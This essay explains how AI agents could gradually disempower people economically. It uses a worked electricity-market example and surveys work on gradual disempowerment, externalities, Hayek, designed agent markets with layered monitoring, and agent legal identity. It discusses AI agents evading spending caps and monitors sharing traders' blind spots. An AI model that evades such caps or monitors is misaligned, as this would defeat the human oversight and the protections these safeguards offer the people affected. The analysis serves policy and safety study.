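Suppose a power grid supplies 100 units of electricity a year and nobody can expand it. People want electricity for their homes, and AI agents want it for computing. Each group spends 5 percent of its wealth on electricity every year.

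| | People's wealth | Agents' wealth | Price of a unit | People use | Agents use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $800 | $200 | $0.50 | 80 units | 20 units |
| Later | $1,000 | $4,000 | $2.50 | 20 units | 80 units |

People's share of total wealth has fallen from 80 to 20 percent, and their share of the electricity has fallen with it. Every trade was voluntary. The agents sold services that customers wanted and saved most of what they earned. If the agents' wealth grows by 14 percent a year and people's by 1 percent, this fall in people's share of wealth takes about 23 years.

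People have 25 percent more dollars than before but use a quarter as much electricity. To keep using 80 units, they would have to spend $800 a year, or four fifths of everything they own. Both rows of the table are Pareto efficient, since giving people more electricity for free would make the agents worse off.

*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) includes a similar jump in a model of investment. Total consumption rises while households' share of it drops, so households gain only if consumption grows by a larger factor than their share shrinks. In the table, total wealth grows fivefold and people's share shrinks to a quarter, which leaves them slightly richer. If total wealth had only tripled, they would have ended up poorer, with $600.

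### Losing influence without theft

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the whole economy without any coordinated grab for power by AI systems. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US economic output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. The economy serves people fairly well because producers need them as customers and workers. If AI does the work more cheaply, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and producers have less reason to make what workers want.

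This can happen without any company intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a rival that lets AI make decisions faster. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes AI more likely to replace those workers. The effects could then spread to politics. A state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, and the companies can use their profits to influence the laws that might have protected workers.

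Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. Relative disempowerment can become absolute if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. The people in the table are richer in dollars, but they may already be unable to afford to heat their homes.

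Where money goes after a purchase also matters. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes two people and an AI that buys only from itself. The people get more per purchase from the AI, but they do best by trading with each other, because money they pay the AI never comes back to them.

Suppose a dollar buys a benefit of 10 from the AI or 6 from the other person, and a benefit in the next round is worth 0.95 times as much as one now. A dollar that passes between two people returns to its first owner every second round. Spending it on the other person is therefore worth 6 + 6 × 0.95² + …, or about 62, while spending it on the AI is worth 10.

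But if a thousand people stand in a ring and each buys from the next, a dollar takes a thousand rounds to return. Buying from a neighbour is then worth only about 6 to the buyer, so everyone switches to the AI. If each person had started with a dollar and everyone had kept buying from their neighbours, each would have received 6 in every round, worth 120 altogether. People in a small group can see their money leaving the group and stop buying from the AI, but a large group would need an agreement to do so.

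*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) reaches a starker result. In its model of an economy of people and AI agents, agents much more powerful than everyone else bring people no economic benefit in any equilibrium. This is hard to reconcile with comparative advantage, which gives even a superior agent a reason to buy from people. The result therefore probably depends on how the model describes what agents can gain from each other.

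### Who owns the agents?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that when human wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income still goes to people. If they do earn wages, competition among copies may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the earnings at more than 50 percent. On this view, the $4,000 in the table belongs to the few people who own the agents, and the danger is that power concentrates among them. The notes add that the process would be slow enough for people to understand it and respond.

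That is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power. It is less reassuring for someone who owns no shares, because she loses her electricity whether an AI or its owner outbids her.

Owning capital may not protect people either. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares people to the landed aristocrats who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Within 100 to 200 years they lost their dominance, in many countries without violence. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they did not need the aristocrats' money. Similarly, investors today can easily buy a fund of large existing companies, but much of the growth may come from new companies outside the fund.

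Commenters on the essay disagree about the history. One points out that the heirs of European nobility are still rich on average. Another argues that aristocrats would have kept their share if the same share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. AI agents might be that devoted. The outcome would then depend on whether each owner's agent invests as skilfully and loyally as the agents it competes with. Owners may find this hard to judge, as they did in Project Deal.

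People who live on capital also depend more on the law than workers do. A worker who loses her savings can earn more. Someone whose work nobody will buy cannot, so she would depend on the state to protect her property when the state no longer needed her labour.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their place will organise and resist, which could slow or reverse the change. This is a reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But Jedlička also thinks that anticipating advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

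Governments could also change how much wealth each group starts with. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that policy can alter both what people own and what it earns. In the electricity market, moving $1,500 from the agents to people would give each group half the wealth and 50 units. The price would stay at $2.50, and nobody would have to decide which home or computer got the power.

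### Harm outside the trade

Redistribution does not help with goods that have no market. Suppose an agent rents a gas generator for a computing job that earns $100 in profit, and the smoke does $150 of damage to the neighbours. The agent and the generator's owner both gain from the rental, so the job goes ahead, even though the neighbours lose more than the job earns. Economists call this damage an externality, and it can continue for years while the rental price stays steady.

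In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that the two sides could bargain. If the company has the right to make smoke, the neighbours could pay it $120 to stop. If the neighbours have the right to clean air, the company would have to offer them at least $150, which is more than the job earns. The job stops in both cases, and as with the flooded valley, the right only determines who pays. If a $30 filter would remove the smoke, they would agree to install one, whoever held the right.

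Such a bargain can fail for three reasons. If no law settles whether the company may make smoke, neither side has anything definite to sell. Bargaining can also cost too much. If 150 neighbours lose $1 each and it costs $2 to negotiate with each of them, the company and neighbours would spend $300 to gain $50. Finally, the neighbours have to know whom to pay or sue, which is hard if ten thousand short-lived agents each run a generator for a minute.

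AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of bargaining, because each neighbour's agent could negotiate for a fraction of a cent. But a neighbour could still falsely claim not to mind the smoke, pay nothing, and breathe clean air if the others pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied this problem of secret limits with two people, and here there are 150. Agents may also make the parties harder to identify, since a principal can create and delete them at will.

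Some resources have no owner. Suppose agents for ten companies draw cooling water from an unowned lake. Each extra unit earns the company that takes it $5 but leaves less water for later, which costs all ten companies $1 each. The company that takes the unit still gains $4, so every agent keeps drawing, even though the other nine companies lose $9 between them. The price of the water stays at zero. An owner or a regulator could stop the waste by charging $10 a unit.

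### General rules or chosen outcomes?

Hayek wanted the law to consist of general rules that apply to everyone and do not aim at particular results. A legislator who doesn't know which company should use the lake can still require all of them to pay for the damage they do. To choose the right user, the legislator would need the scattered knowledge that prices convey. Duke Magazine's *Thoughts on an ever-changing market system* quotes Hayek as saying that the task of economics is to show people "how little they really know about what they imagine they can design".

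Hayek's rules allowed some government action. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that property rights alone cannot deal with the smoke and noise of factories, and that a rich society can guarantee everyone a basic minimum of food, shelter and clothing. But he opposed wage floors, collective bargaining and government efforts to manage total spending, and believed his economics supported these views.

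Bowles, Kirman and Sethi (2017), in *Retrospectives*, accept much of Hayek's economics but deny that his policies follow from it. In Hayek's example, manufacturers respond to a higher price of tin by using less, which limits the rise. But a speculator who sees the price rise may infer that somebody knows about a shortage, and buy tin to hoard. This pushes the price up further and gives the next speculator more reason to buy. The more information prices convey, the more traders can gain by reading them this way. In their VoxEU summary, they add that borrowing can turn a small piece of bad news into forced sales, and that mispriced assets then mislead the producers of ordinary goods.

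This criticism is stronger for AI agents, because they can act on a price in moments and may all draw the same inference from it if they run on similar models. But the criticism does not show that a regulator would do better. For evidence that one would, Bowles points in a Santa Fe Institute article to the Nordic countries, which adopted policies that Hayek opposed and remained free and economically dynamic.

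Hayek's argument that officials know too little works well against an official who decides which agent should win a trade. It is much weaker against a rule that limits how fast any agent may sell, because an official can set the limit without knowing what the price should be. Such a rule is also general in Hayek's sense. Such safeguards are therefore compatible with his view of knowledge, though he might have disliked some of them.

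### An economy designed for agents

Tomašev and colleagues want people to design agent markets before unplanned ones emerge. They classify these markets by whether anyone designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy.

| | Open to the human economy | Sealed off from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unplanned** | Agents buy and sell in existing markets | Agents trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is impractical |
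| **Designed** | Agents use their own currency, with controlled exchange into dollars | Agents trade in a test market that cannot affect outsiders |

They think the world is heading for an unplanned, open market, where a sudden crash among agents could spread to everyone else. A sealed market would be safe but useless, because nothing it produced would reach anyone. They therefore favour a partial barrier, such as a separate currency that people can exchange for dollars only under supervision. No single company can create this barrier, because its rivals could keep trading outside it.

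Within such a market, the auctions with equal starting budgets would weigh each user's wants equally. Suppose two people's agents want the same holiday apartment. One agent gives way in return for some of the other's currency, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. But if users can freely buy each other's currency with dollars, the richest can buy the most, and wealth determines influence again. A barrier between the currency and dollars prevents this, but it also stops someone who badly needs rent money from selling her share to pay the rent. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would also need some other way to have their wants counted.

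One person could also claim a thousand budgets by pretending to be a thousand people. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a unique human being, for example through an iris scan or the word of people the system has already verified. Each agent would have a lasting digital identity and carry signed records of its past trades. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. For instance, it could prove that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget.

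Oversight would have three levels. Programs would monitor trades as they happened and enforce simple rules. Other programs would review whatever looked suspicious and could freeze an account or a trade while they collected evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest cases, using records that nobody could alter. This system would be fast enough for a market of agents, but monitoring programs that ran on the same models as the traders might miss the same problems the traders miss.

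These proposals are mostly untried, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing them first in supervised pilots, such as running a campus's electricity supply or sharing out water in a farming district.

### Who answers for an agent?

A court cannot penalise an agent it cannot identify. Hadfield and Koh point out that people had to invent legal identity for themselves and for companies. In ancient Athens, a man had to register as a citizen before he could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. When Hadfield and Koh revised their survey in December 2025, AI agents still lacked a comparable system.

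One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for what it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "make $1 million" will not foresee much of what it does. Another solution is to make the agent a legal person, with assets that a court can seize, but this works only if the agent owns enough to cover the damage. For agents that act together, Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding the whole group responsible, much as the law treats a company.

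Registration would also let traders look up an agent's past conduct. Hadfield and Koh warn that permanent records could shut out an agent for one accidental breach, while weak records would let agents erase or falsify their history. They also expect governments to license agents for sensitive work such as law and finance. To set sensible standards, regulators would need information about training that AI companies now keep secret.

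### Safeguards in use

Financial markets already have several of these safeguards. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, halt it again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. These circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulators, limit the size of their orders and be able to cancel all of them at once. Such rules cover an AI agent that trades shares for a firm, but not one that negotiates the price of a bicycle. Circuit breakers also can't work for private bargains between agents, because there is no common price to monitor and no exchange that can stop trading.

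A directive that the European Union adopted in 2024 makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable for injury, damaged property and lost data even if they were not negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not compensate someone whose agent overpaid.

Researchers have tested some safeguards on AI agents, mainly in simulations. Trading caps, combined with other measures, softened market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation, and outside enforcement reduced collusion in *Institutional AI*. The $100 budgets in Project Deal limited what anyone could lose, but those agents had no reason to evade the limit, so the experiment does not show how well a cap would restrain an agent that did.

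Caps, circuit breakers and liability work best against sudden losses or harm that a court can trace to somebody. In the electricity market, the price rose by only about 7 percent a year, and no agent did anything a court could hold it liable for. All of these safeguards could have been in force while people's share fell from 80 units to 20.
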